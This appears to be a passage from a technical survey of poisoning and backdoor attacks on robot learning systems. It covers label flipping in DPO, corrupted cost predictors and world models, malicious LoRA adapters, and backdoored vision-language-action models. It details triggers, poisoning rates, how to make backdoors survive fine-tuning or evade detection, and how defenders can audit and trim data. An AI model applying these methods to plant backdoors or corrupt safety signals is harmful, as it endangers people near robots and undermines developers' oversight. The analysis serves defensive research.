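When an RLHF learner's judge computes a weighted sum of features, the attacker needs the fitted weights to make the target policy better than every policy that differs from it in one action. Banihashem and colleagues use the same test for poisoned rewards. Each comparison the attacker adds pulls the weights towards values that pass this test, and the honest comparisons pull them back. The number of comparisons the attacker must add therefore grows in proportion to the honest dataset, so collecting more honest data doesn't change the share of the data that the attacker must supply.

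The proofs assume that the attacker knows the environment completely and can produce a pair of runs with any desired difference in features. The second assumption is probably easier to meet with text than with robot recordings, which must obey physics. Nika and colleagues also find that when the target is far from the reference policy, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference than RLHF does. A robot that starts from a careful reference policy may therefore be somewhat harder to corrupt through DPO.

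Attackers who can't add comparisons may still be able to flip existing labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses this case for DPO with log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of features determines how likely each action is. It proves that flipping a given label has the same effect throughout training on the gradient, which is the direction and strength with which the data push the policy's weights.

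Suppose the policy currently implies a 90% chance that the labelled winner is better. The correct label pushes the weights towards the winner with strength 0.1, because little remains to learn, while the flipped label pushes them towards the loser with strength 0.9. Flipping the label therefore changes the push by 1.0. If the policy implies only a 60% chance, the two pushes are 0.4 and 0.6, so the change is still 1.0. The full change is 1.0 multiplied by β, a DPO setting, and by the difference between the two options' features.

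An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of each possible flip before training starts. The flips have to add up to a vector that cancels g†, the push that the honest data would exert on a policy already at the target. A single flip contributes at most 2β, which gives a minimum:

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

With β = 0.1 and a g† of length 100, the attacker needs at least 500 flips and may need more. Some targets are impossible because no set of flips in the dataset adds up to the required vector. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every dataset.

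Yang and colleagues proposed two approximate methods and tested them on artificial data and on human preferences between texts. The methods' success depended heavily on the dataset. For instance, a method that picks one flip at a time worked much better when the comparisons differed from each other in distinct ways.

The effect of a flip is also constant for a reward model that is linear in its features, so the theory covers a simple judge as well as DPO. In a deep network, the effect changes as the weights change. An attacker who poisons a large robot model would therefore have to estimate it, and the minimum above would not apply without modification.

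### Removing the most influential comparisons

A defender can also calculate in advance how large an effect flipping each label would have. The size depends on how much the two options differ, not on which one is labelled "preferred", so an attacker can't hide it by flipping the label. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this in a method called Trim-K. If the attacker can flip at most K labels, the defender removes the K comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives the influential ones less weight. Neither version tries to identify the false labels.

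Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons and the attacker can flip 100. The 100 most influential comparisons have an impact of 0.2 each, and the others have at most 0.05. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 100 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.002. Trimming the 100 most influential comparisons lowers the limit to 100 × 0.05 / 9,900, or about 0.0005.

But trimming also discards honest information, which shifts the gradient even without an attack. The simplest bound in the paper allows up to 0.0025 for this shift, which brings the guaranteed total to 0.003, worse than the 0.002 without any defence. The guaranteed total would be worse with any other numbers too, because the bound for lost information already includes the whole effect of the strongest possible flips.

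Trimming is therefore worthwhile only if the removed comparisons contained much the same information as the rest, in which case the actual loss is far below the bound. A defender can't measure that loss exactly without clean labels. Yang and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't predict which method will do best against a particular attack. In their experiments, all on language datasets, full trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the influential comparisons.

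The lost information could matter a great deal for safety, because the comparisons with the largest differences may well be those that compare a crash with a careful run. If 200 of the 10,000 comparisons concern a hazard and all 100 removed comparisons are among them, the defence discards half of the evidence about that hazard. The developer also has to guess K, and guessing too high removes more honest comparisons.

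The safety ranking in *SAFER* suggests a more selective defence. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 4% of comparisons, and the smaller model's safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Flipping a comparison reverses the sign of that comparison's safety score, so flips of the strongest safety examples should rank at the bottom, where this method would remove them. But the experiment cleaned ordinary data, not data that an attacker had poisoned. The ranking also comes from a reward model, which the same attack might already have corrupted.

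### Cost predictors that rank plans

Some robots use a judge during operation as well as training. A planner with a world model generates many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, uses the judge to score the results and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It then takes a new camera picture and starts again. In a common version, the planner searches in rounds before each action, keeping the best sequences from one round and generating similar ones for the next.

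In this invented example, a robot scores each plan by subtracting its predicted cost from its predicted reward. An attacker has altered the cost predictor so that it outputs only a tenth of the true cost of touching glasses.

| Plan | Reward | True cost | Score with the true cost | Score with the false cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the glasses | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Along their edge | 8 | 3 | 5 | 7.7 |
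| Around them | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7.0 |

The order reverses completely, and the next round of the search generates more routes through the glasses. The same error affects every plan near a glass, in every task where the robot uses the predictor. If the predictor instead subtracted 5 points from every plan's cost, the order would stay the same, but a planner that rejects plans above a cost limit would accept some that it should reject.

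In their July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues warn that a planner with a poisoned cost model may prefer high-reward but unsafe futures without any sign of this in the usual measures of task success. The works they cite for this warning explain how safe reinforcement learning separates reward from cost, but none demonstrates such an attack. The survey also cites *TRAP* (2026), which gives direct evidence that an attacker can disturb the ranking of plans, but its attack acts on a finished model at run time and doesn't poison a cost predictor.

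The closest demonstration is the backdoor in *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026). The attacker alters a world model before its release and leaves the victim's planner, goals and data unchanged. When a visual trigger appears, the model maps the scene to one particular internal state. Around that state, its predictions give the lowest cost to plans that begin with the attacker's chosen action, so the planner selects that action through its normal search.

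They tested this in four simulated tasks. An alignment of 1 means the robot's action points exactly in the attacker's chosen direction, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Task | Success with a clean model | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, trigger | Alignment under the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 81% | 78% | 11% | 0.95 |
| Moving between two rooms | 88% | 87% | 29% | 0.89 |
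| Pushing an object | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Handling a cube | 72% | 67% | 25% | 0.69 |

In clean models, the same trigger produced an alignment of about zero, so its appearance alone doesn't explain the result. In the reaching task, changing the number of candidate plans or search rounds barely weakened the attack. When the researchers left out the part of the attack that shapes the ranking of plans, alignment in that task fell to 0.14, so steering the robot depended on corrupting the ranking. The attack still made the robot fail without that part, with success in only 4% of triggered trials.

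The cost in these tests measured how well a plan reached a goal, not how many safety violations it caused. An attacker could probably use the same mechanism to hide a collision, but the experiment doesn't show how reliably that would work, and it involved no physical robot.

A planner can also misjudge safety when its cost function is correct. If the world model predicts that the arm will miss a glass that it will in fact hit, a perfect cost function returns zero. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, corrupted such predictions through the data used to update a world model. They changed the recorded next state in at most 10% of 5,000 records and left the actions and rewards unchanged, so an audit of the reward column would find nothing.

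The designed attack lowered average reward by 4% to 25% in twelve simulated tasks. The largest loss was in a task with a running four-legged body, where reward fell from 637 to 478. Random changes to the data lowered it only to 607. In two tasks, random changes did more damage than the attack: slightly more in a block-stacking task, and more than twice as much in a pushing task. In the main tests, the attacker knew the victim model's weights and aimed to worsen performance in general. Hu and colleagues didn't measure collisions or other safety costs.

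Some developers use a world model as a safety checker that approves or blocks actions. If the planner and the checker share one corrupted model, the checker repeats the planner's mistake. Liu and colleagues propose counting how often a checker predicts that an action is safe but the robot then causes a safety violation. This count requires each prediction to be recorded with its outcome, and according to the survey, no public benchmark does this.

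### Passing false labels on to other models

World models can also generate training data. A developer who needs more examples of a robot near glassware can have a video model produce them, then train a policy on them. Liu and colleagues warn that one compromised generator could supply poisoned examples to many robots whose developers never handled the original false data.

Suppose a compromised generator produces videos in which a robot arm bumps a glass and the glass always stays upright. An honest annotator who marks only broken or fallen glasses gives each video a cost of zero. Comparing the labels with the videos wouldn't reveal the problem, because each label matches its video even though it would be wrong for a real kitchen. A developer would have to check the videos against real contacts between arms and glasses.

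The survey supports this warning with attacks that control what image and video generators produce, but those attacks don't include training a robot on the output. The experiments by Riaño and colleagues come closer because they include policies that other people train inside a compromised world model.

In that version, the victim takes the supplied model, trains it on clean data to predict a new reward, and then trains a new policy on runs the model simulates. Near one internal state, the model predicts that the attacker's chosen action keeps the state stable and that every other action leads to a bad one. The policy therefore learns to take the chosen action there, even though the trigger never appears in its training. Later, the trigger makes the model encode the camera image as that state, and the policy takes the attacker's action.

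A simulated walking body trained this way scored 961 without the trigger, compared with 958 for a policy trained in a clean model, and 42 with the trigger. A four-legged body's score fell from 519 to 209 with the trigger, but it scored 697 with a clean model, so a buyer who had a clean model for comparison might have noticed the lower score even without the trigger. The attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the attack also disrupted a policy that the victim trained to run. That policy's score dropped from 445 to 40, although two of its six joints moved opposite to the direction the attacker wanted.

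These results show that a compromised world model can plant behaviour in a policy trained on clean data, but they don't show that it can teach the policy a false standard of safety, which would affect the robot without any trigger.

A vision-language judge could spread false labels even if its own training was sound. Such models read text in images, and Liu and colleagues describe attacks in which a robot's model treats words in a scene as instructions. If a judge has the same weakness, a sign in the background of a recording could make it assign a lower cost. The false costs would stay in the dataset after scoring and affect every policy trained on them.

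## Malicious adapters and compromised robot models

A developer with clean data, accurate cost labels and a trustworthy judge can still end up with a dangerous robot by installing weights that someone else trained. An adapter modifies a finished model, and its effect on safety depends on that model.

### Bypassing the safety signal or corrupting it

Suppose the mug robot has learned from accurate costs to go around the glasses. An adapter on its policy can make it reach through them instead. The cost labels, the critic and the budget κ were all correct, but they acted only during training, and λ no longer rises when the robot hits a glass. The adapter bypasses the safety signal by changing the behaviour learned from it, and needs no trigger. Tcheng and Zhu's tiny correction made a simulated arm carry objects higher, and a similar one could presumably make an arm carry them lower, into the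 glasses.

A malicious adapter on a reward model, cost model or safety monitor corrupts that model's output without modifying the policy directly. If an adapted cost model records only one in ten contacts while a new policy trains on its scores, λ stays at zero, as in the earlier example of a faulty log, and the policy learns the direct reach. An adapted monitor that checks actions while the robot runs approves reaches that it should block.

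The difference affects testing and repair. An independent contact counter exposes a bypass as soon as the robot misbehaves, but a compromised monitor may record no contact. Deleting a malicious adapter from a policy restores the original policy, unless someone has merged the two. Deleting one from a cost model also restores the original model, but any policy trained on the false scores keeps the behavior it learned.

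Researchers have demonstrated bypassing on simulated and physical robots. None of the experiments below tested a malicious adapter on a robot's reward model, cost model or monitor. There is no obvious technical obstacle to doing so, because many learned judges are language or vision-language models that accept adapters in the same way. It is not yet known how much such an adapter would change a robot trained on the judge's scores.

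The bypass experiments measured failed or substituted tasks, not safety costs, so they don't show whether an adapter can push a constrained policy such as SafeVLA over its cost budget.

### How an adapter becomes malicious

An attacker can train an adapter on a poisoned mix of normal examples and examples that pair a trigger with the attacker's chosen output. Nobody else sees this data, so the poisoning rate can be far higher than in a shared dataset.

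An attacker can also combine a benign adapter that has a good reputation with a malicious one and share the result as a single file. The combined adapter can keep most of the benign one's skill if the malicious part has little effect without the trigger.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a benign adapter without its training data. They had a language model write sample inputs for the adapter's task, recorded the adapter's answers and used the pairs to train a heavily poisoned version. They then merged this version with the original, keeping the original's values where they mattered most for the normal task. In tests on public adapters for language models, not robot models, the planted behaviour appeared without its trigger 50% to 70% less often than with earlier methods.

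Users have few ways to tell a malicious adapter from a safe one. Large base models usually come from well-known organisations, but individual developers upload most adapters, and no authority certifies them. Chen and colleagues counted more than 3,000 adapters for the Llama family of language models on Hugging Face. About 89% of the adapters in their survey either came without their training data or used public datasets directly. A user who can't inspect the data will probably choose an adapter by its performance, and a careful attacker will make sure a malicious adapter still performs well.

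The same reasoning applies to whole models. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who fine-tunes a model for household robots and publishes it as an ordinary improved version. Users see that it does well on standard tasks and install it.

### The NDSS study and its robot case

In *The Philosopher's Stone* (NDSS security symposium, 2025), Dong, Xue and colleagues built malicious adapters by both routes for versions of the language models LLaMA and ChatGLM2 with up to 33 billion parameters. They assumed the attacker had only consumer graphics cards, which are enough to train an adapter.

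The POLISHED attack uses a stronger language model to rewrite poisoned examples so that the trigger and the target output fit naturally into the text. The adapter can then learn the link between the two as if it were knowledge about the subject, instead of memorising an odd string, as it would in a cruder attack. An attacker without a suitable dataset can use the FUSION attack, which trains a heavily poisoned adapter on unrelated text and merges it with a popular benign adapter.

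With 5% of the data poisoned, FUSION raised the probability that a 13-billion-parameter model would produce the attacker's keywords from about 50% to nearly 100%. It also worked on Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other developers derived from LLaMA. One malicious file could therefore affect products built on different models derived from the same base model. GPT-4 and human raters both judged that models with the malicious adapters answered ordinary questions about as well as models with benign adapters, or better.

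Dong and colleagues' evidence about robots is more limited than their summary suggests. They connected a model to LangChain, software that lets a language model run commands on a computer. When a normal-looking request contained the trigger, the model used its tools to download a program chosen by the attacker, with a success rate of up to 86%. They say real malware could take control of a robot driven by a language model, but they used a harmless script instead. The experiment is evidence that an adapter can compromise the computer that controls a robot, but it doesn't measure what the robot would do next.

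### From the adapter to the wheels

In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested whether an adapter could directly change a robot's movement. Their robots ran on ROS 2, a widely used middleware that passes messages between the programs for a robot's sensors, planning and motors.

In this system, a user gives an instruction such as "move forward". A language model turns it into a short record in JSON, a standard text format, with values for forward speed, turning speed and duration. A control program reads the record and publishes a velocity command, which the robot carries out. The control program can check that the record has the right format, but a valid record for a left turn looks the same whether or not the user asked for one.

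The attacker supplies a malicious adapter and has no other access. The attacker controls neither ROS 2 nor what users later say to the robot, so the trigger has to be a phrase users might say anyway. The planted behaviour was a left turn. An attack counted as successful only if the robot turned left in response to an instruction that contained the trigger and asked for a different movement.

The researchers made adapters for four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and a version of DeepSeek-R1. For each kind of attack they used about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 37.5%. That rate would be conspicuous in a shared dataset but is no drawback for an attacker who keeps the data private. They ran the tests in Turtlesim, a very simple ROS 2 simulator, and on a small physical car made by Yahboom.

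One kind of adapter targeted the model's reasoning. In this version of the system, the model first wrote an instruction in plain language and then, in response to another prompt, the JSON record. The trigger changed the plain-language instruction, so a request to move forward could produce an instruction to turn left. But when prompted for the JSON record, the model usually produced the forward command the user had requested, and the robot moved correctly.

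Other adapters linked the trigger directly to the JSON record for a left turn. These succeeded on about 83% of triggered prompts, averaged over the four models, and the robot still carried out more than 93% of ordinary instructions correctly. Responses still took less than a second, excluding those from the DeepSeek model, whose response times became erratic after fine-tuning.

An intermediate step in plain language therefore isn't a reliable defence. It helped here because the model saw the user's words again before writing the command. In a system where ordinary software translates the plan straight into movement, a false plan would probably reach the motors. An attacker who knows the command format can also target it directly, and frameworks such as ROS-LLM and ROSGPT use standard formats. The attack makes the command contradict the user's instruction, and the study's defence looks for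 that mismatch.

The 83% figure is hard to interpret for physical robots. Xie and Wei-Kocsis don't report the number of trials or separate the simulator results from the car's. The robots also had only four basic movements, and an unwanted left turn is dangerous only in some places.

The attack may be less stealthy than the researchers suggest. Before the attack, the system carried out nearly 100% of ordinary instructions correctly. If that falls to 93%, the system gets about one in fourteen wrong, and an owner would probably notice.

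### Backdoors in vision-language-action models

A VLA's output directly specifies the arm's movement, so an attacker has no separate command format to target. Any planted change in that output changes what the robot does.

*BadVLA* (2025) presents an early backdoor for these models. The attacker is a training provider with full access to the weights and the training process. The attacker first trains the image-processing part of the model so that normal scenes produce almost the same internal features as before, while scenes with the trigger produce very different ones. The similarity between the two sets of features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean data.

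The rest of the model never learns how to act on the unusual features. When the trigger appears, the arm starts its movement normally, then gradually drifts off course and fails to grasp the object. When the trigger was an everyday object, the success rate was 95% to 100% without it and 0% to 5% with it on four sets of tasks in LIBERO, a standard simulator for robot arms at a table. The tests involved no physical robot.

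In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reran this attack on three VLAs in LIBERO. When the trigger was an object in the simulated scene, the models failed about 98% of the time. The basic result therefore replicates outside the original study, at least in the same simulator.

Li and colleagues trained robot models to carry out a complete sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, such as picking up a different object and putting it somewhere else, rather than just fail the task. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations and used an object and a phrase together as the trigger. In simulation, the attacker's sequence succeeded in 75% of triggered trials with OpenVLA, 52% with SpatialVLA and 48% with π₀-fast. On a physical Franka arm running π₀-fast, it succeeded in 50%.

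*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the poisoning rate to 1%. When the trigger object appeared, the arm was supposed to ignore its instruction, pick up that object and place it stably on a plate. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO task sets, with 500 clean and 500 triggered trials for each model in each set. The scores for unpoisoned models come from earlier publications, so the test conditions may differ slightly.

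| Model | Clean success, unpoisoned | Clean success, poisoned | Attacker's task completed | Best earlier attack at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 10.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 17.2% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 91.1% | 78.3% | 17.9% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9% | 93.2% | 80.3% | 16.6% |

The earlier attacks often stopped the robot from doing its own task without making it complete the attacker's, so counting failures alone would overstate how much control an attacker has. In one set of tasks, the GoBA attack made OpenVLA-OFT fail 94.2% of its instructions, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 35.6% of trials. In another set, the arm nearly always approached the right object under every attack, but under the earlier ones it then often failed to release the object properly or to leave it standing on the plate.

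The attack also worked on a physical AgileX PiPER arm. Huang and colleagues trained π₀.₅ on 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials and completed the attacker's task in 46, though the attacker's success rate was only 40% in one of the four settings. Without the trigger, the poisoning had little effect on performance. The arm succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for an arm trained only on clean data.

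To get these results at a 1% rate, the attacker needed more than the ability to add two recordings to a shared dataset. The attacker used the model's weights to design the trigger's appearance and also controlled the training, which kept the updates from clean and poisoned data in separate adapters before merging them. With an ordinary single adapter instead, the attacker's task succeeded in 68.8% of trials, compared with 86.4% for the full method on the same task set. With the full training method but a trigger that hadn't been designed this way, success was only 20.4%. Someone who could supply only data might therefore manage a weaker attack if they had a copy of the model to design the trigger with.

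Backdoors also work in models that choose whole steps, such as "pick up the knife", instead of arm movements. Zhan and colleagues tested such models in two simulated household environments, where the planted plans took nine steps on average and succeeded up to 80% of the time. They also attacked GPT-4o, whose weights aren't public, through its provider's fine-tuning service. Simple fine-tuning on mixed data was unreliable. The planted behaviour appeared in up to 80% of cases without the trigger, so ordinary testing can expose a poorly made backdoor.

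### Whether later clean training removes the backdoor

Developers usually fine-tune a downloaded VLA on recordings of their own robot and tasks. This can leave a backdoor in place, because clean recordings don't contain the trigger and so nothing in the training penalises the planted response. The backdoor weakens only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights that produce it.

The two main studies of this question measure success with a composite score:

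attack score = (1 − S_trigger / N_trigger) × (S_clean / N_clean)

S is the backdoored model's task success, N is a normal model's, and the score can't exceed 100%. For example, in one LIBERO task set a normal model succeeded in 96.2% of trials with the trigger and 96.9% without it. The backdoored model succeeded in 2.0% with the trigger and 95.6% without it, which gives a score of 96.6%. The score is higher when the model fails with the trigger present, whatever the arm does instead, and works normally without it. Unlike an attack success rate, it isn't a share of trials.

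In its own tests, *BadVLA* planted a backdoor using one LIBERO task set and then fine-tuned the model on clean data from another. Over the twelve combinations, clean success on the new tasks averaged 91% and the attack score 93%. Poorer clean performance lowers the attack score, which explains the lowest result, 71.2%. Clean success in that case was 70.0%, compared with 98.3% for a normal model, and 70.0 divided by 98.3 is 0.712. The arm must therefore have failed every time the trigger appeared. The same calculation implies no success with the trigger in at least ten of the twelve combinations.

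Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached a very different result for the same attack in *Inject Once Survive Later*. After they fine-tuned models on clean data, BadVLA's average score in LIBERO was 31.7% with OpenVLA and 45.2% with π₀.₅. They argue that the attack depends on an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. BadVLA keeps the image-processing part frozen during its own clean training, and the planted features would survive if later fine-tuning also kept it frozen. This could explain the disagreement, but nobody appears to have run both tests under the same conditions.

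Zhou and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive the user's fine-tuning. They fine-tuned clean models on several tasks and measured which parts changed least. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that read the arm's joint positions and produce its movements. The attacker plants the backdoor only in the stable parts, releases the model, and has no access to the user's data or training afterward.

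The table shows average results after the user's clean fine-tuning. SimplerEnv is another robot-arm simulator, and the Franka arm is physical.

| Model and setting | Clean success, normal model | Clean success, backdoored | Success with trigger, backdoored | Attack score | BadVLA's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π₀.₅, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
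| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

A comparison within the study supports this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in the parts that change most, it scored only 10.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 42.2% when they planted it throughout the model. A simple attack that pairs a fixed patch in the image with a false action fell to 7.8%. Clean fine-tuning can therefore largely remove a backdoor that was not designed to survive it.

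On the physical Franka arm, the trigger lowered the success rate from 28% to 5%. This drop is real but modest in absolute terms, because the arm already failed most trials without the trigger. In the simulated π₀.₅ tests, the backdoor also lowered the success rate by six percentage points even without the trigger, which a buyer could notice by comparing the model with a clean one.

Huang and colleagues tested persistence with a stricter measure, the share of trials in which the arm completed the attacker's task. They fine-tuned a poisoned OpenVLA-OFT on clean data from one LIBERO task set. The share fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 training steps and to 73.4% after 5,000. Clean success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the decline probably came from the arm getting worse at handling objects in general. They had also merged the malicious adapter into the model's weights before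 release, so the user had no separate file to delete.

These experiments used limited fine-tuning, mostly on tasks similar to those in the attacker's data. Much longer training, or training that deliberately changes the stable parts, might remove more of the backdoor. A developer who freezes the image-processing part to save memory would leave any backdoor there untouched.

### Trust in shared robot data

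An attacker can compromise a robot model without publishing one, by sharing recordings that developers train on. Projects such as LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, let people with inexpensive robot arms record and share demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera (2026) point out in *!Imperio, smolVLA* that this practice relies on contributors whose honesty nobody guarantees. Community data also go into base models that others download.

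One experiment tested the risk on smolVLA, a small model from the LeRobot project, with a physical SO-101 arm that had to put a Lego brick on a black square. One model was trained on 320 clean demonstrations, a second on the same data plus one poisoned demonstration, and a third on the same data plus three. In the poisoned recordings, the instruction contained a trigger word and the arm's recorded action was a single fixed position. The attacker needs to contribute data but doesn't need access to the model or its training.

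| Poisoned demonstrations | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Each figure with the trigger word comes from 90 trials. With three poisoned demonstrations, the arm moved to the fixed position and stayed there. With one poisoned demonstration, the arm still moved roughly as it should but almost never placed the brick. The trigger word worked at the beginning, middle or end of an instruction, although the poisoned demonstrations had it only at the beginning.

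The top row shows that an unfamiliar word lowers even the unpoisoned model's success rate, so the attack accounts for only part of the drop from 50%. The fair baseline is 27.8%, or 25 successes in 90 trials. The poisoned data still made a clear difference, reducing the successes to six and then to none.

Bühler and Schutera note that the LeRobot community collection contained about 22,900 demonstrations, so 1% would be roughly 230. An attacker could make that many poisoned demonstrations without a robot by reusing existing images. It is still unclear whether the attack needs a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of recordings. Research on language models has found that the number of poisoned examples required can stay nearly constant as models grow. If the same is true of robot models, a large shared collection would be easier to poison.

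However, this attack would be easy to catch, because each poisoned demonstration repeats one camera image and one action for the whole recording. A search for recordings in which nothing moves would find them.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, describe poisoned demonstrations that are much harder to recognise. Many VLAs plan several movements at a time and carry them all out before using a new camera image. Each movement is relative to the last position, so small errors add up. If a model plans ten movements and each is 2 mm off in the same direction, the arm is 20 mm off before it can correct itself, which could be enough to miss a handle or hit a glass.

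The attack adds such errors smoothly and only during the critical approach to an object, so the altered recordings look like successful demonstrations. In LIBERO, it succeeded 93.2% of the time with less than 2% of the data poisoned, and the clean success rate was 95.3%. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, so a data supplier could more realistically carry out this attack than the 1% attack by Huang and colleagues.

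### Real incidents

No real-world attack through a malicious robot adapter appears to be publicly known. After reporting their findings to Hugging Face, Dong and colleagues searched a software vulnerability platform and found no reports of malicious adapters of any kind.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such adapters don't exist, because even a triggered backdoor can look like ordinary failure. In the three experiments on physical arms that give a score for an unpoisoned model, the arm failed in 38% to 71% of normal trials, so its owner would have little reason to suspect an attack if it dropped another object.

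## Detecting and repairing poisoned rewards and costs

A developer who suspects tampering has three separate tasks: finding the false labels, training a policy that stays safe even if some of them remain, and repairing a policy that has already learned from them. Doing one well doesn't accomplish the others. For example, a random check can prove that a dataset contains false labels without finding them all, but the repair method described below works only with a complete list of them.

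### Checks that can expose a false label

As with rewards, the most direct check is to recalculate the cost from the logged positions and contacts and compare it with the recorded label. For example, a step in which the robot's elbow overlaps a glass can't have a true cost of zero. This check would probably expose the Max Cost attack by Jiang and colleagues, which set the costs of hazardous recordings to zero but kept their states and actions. In AntVelocity, a developer would only have to compare each logged speed with the limit.

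Recalculating rewards and costs can miss tampering if the inputs are also false. For example, a compromised simulator can report a false position together with a cost that matches it. Developers also cannot recalculate labels from a person or a learned judge, because these labels follow no rule that could be reapplied.

For those labels, the developer can compare two independent labellers. If each misses 10% of contacts at random, they disagree on 18% of contacts and both miss 1%. If an attacker controls one labeller and erases half of the contacts it records, disagreement rises to 54%. But two judges trained on the same poisoned comparisons are not independent, and may agree on a false answer.

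TraCeS, the method by Low and colleagues that infers costs from accepted and rejected recordings, could serve as a second labeller. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies these factors to estimate the probability that the recording is still acceptable. A factor of 0.3 means the probability drops sharply at that step, so a developer could check whether the cost log is missing a violation there. Low and colleagues designed the factors for training policies, not for audits, and caution that they don't necessarily recover the true costs. The probability drops only a little at a dangerous step that also appears often in accepted recordings.

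Outlier tests look for records that differ from the rest. Crude poison may be easy to spot. Jiang and colleagues' published procedure gives every poisoned step in an attack the same reward value, so counting repeated values might be enough. An erased contact is harder to find because it leaves a zero, the most common value in most cost columns. A useful test therefore has to check the cost against the robot's position and movement. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that current algorithms are vulnerable to changes that follow the data's normal patterns, and calls for defences that go beyond simple outlier detection.

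Once developers find a false label, they can use records of where the data came from to identify other labels from the same supplier, though the records can't show that a label is false. In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping such records for demonstrations, simulator assets and generated recordings. They also recommend keeping robot logs, human corrections, simulator output and trusted test runs apart before using them to update a model.

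### How many labels to check

If a share q of the labels is false and an auditor checks n labels at random, the chance of finding at least one false label is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of the labels are false, an auditor who recognises every false label needs to check 299 randomly chosen labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor recognises only 80% of false labels, the number rises to 373. Finding no false labels in a sample of 299 doesn't prove that the dataset is clean. If 0.5% of the labels are false, a random sample of that size contains none of them 22% of the time.

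Random checks work badly when the attacker changes only labels for rare hazards. Suppose a dataset has a million steps, the robot touches a glass in 1,000 of them, and the attacker erases half of those contacts from the labels. Only 0.05% of all labels are false, so 299 random checks have a 14% chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 5,990 checks.

The auditor needs far fewer checks when sampling only steps in which the arm was close to a glass. If there are 10,000 such steps and they include all 500 false labels, the error rate among them is 5%, and 59 checks are enough. The auditor has to select these steps by the arm's position rather than by recorded cost, because the erased contacts are now labeled zero and would not appear in a sample of recorded contacts. To find inflated costs, the auditor can instead sample the recorded violations. An auditor who doesn't know which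 hazard the attacker chose needs a separate sample for each kind of hazard.

Poison that fills whole recordings is easier to find. In the Safe-RULE study, 5% or 15% of the data was poisoned. If the recordings are of similar length, replaying 59 of them at the 5% rate, or 19 at the 15% rate, gives a 95% chance of including a poisoned one.

The 299 checks can reveal poisoning, but they leave most of the false labels in place. If 1% of a million labels are false, they find about three of the 10,000. The developer can then roughly estimate how many labels are false, but has to find the other 9,997 or so some other way.

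### Comparing predicted with observed cost

A developer can also test the trained robot with a trustworthy contact counter and compare the count with the cost critic's prediction. In the earlier two-route example, if an attacker erases 20% of the short route's contacts, the critic's predicted average is 25 contacts per trip, but the true average is 30.9. Because trips vary between 5 and 40 contacts, it takes about 27 trips before the expected gap is twice its standard error. If the attacker erases 10%, it takes about 170 trips.

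Comparing each route separately is much quicker. With 20% of the contacts erased, the critic predicts 32 contacts for the short route, and the robot makes 40 on its first such trip. An average over all trips hides this gap because the detour's predictions are correct.

A gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove an attack, because offline critics also misjudge actions that the data cover poorly. Several of the algorithms in the Safe-RULE study exceed their limits even on clean data. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor if its trigger doesn't appear in the test.

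For a model that approves actions while the robot runs, the equivalent measure is how often an action it predicted to be safe causes a violation. This rate can be low even when the model approves many of the unsafe actions. Suppose it sees 10,000 proposed actions, 100 of them unsafe, and approves 9,930, including 30 of the unsafe ones. Only 0.3% of its approvals are wrong, but it has approved 30% of the unsafe actions. The share of unsafe actions approved is harder to measure because the robot never carries out the blocked actions, so someone has to simulate them to find out which would have caused violations.

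The audit formula also applies to this measure. If 299 approved actions produce no violation, testers can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a lower rate. Liu and colleagues also want tests to continue after the attack ends, to check whether false experience still affects the robot.

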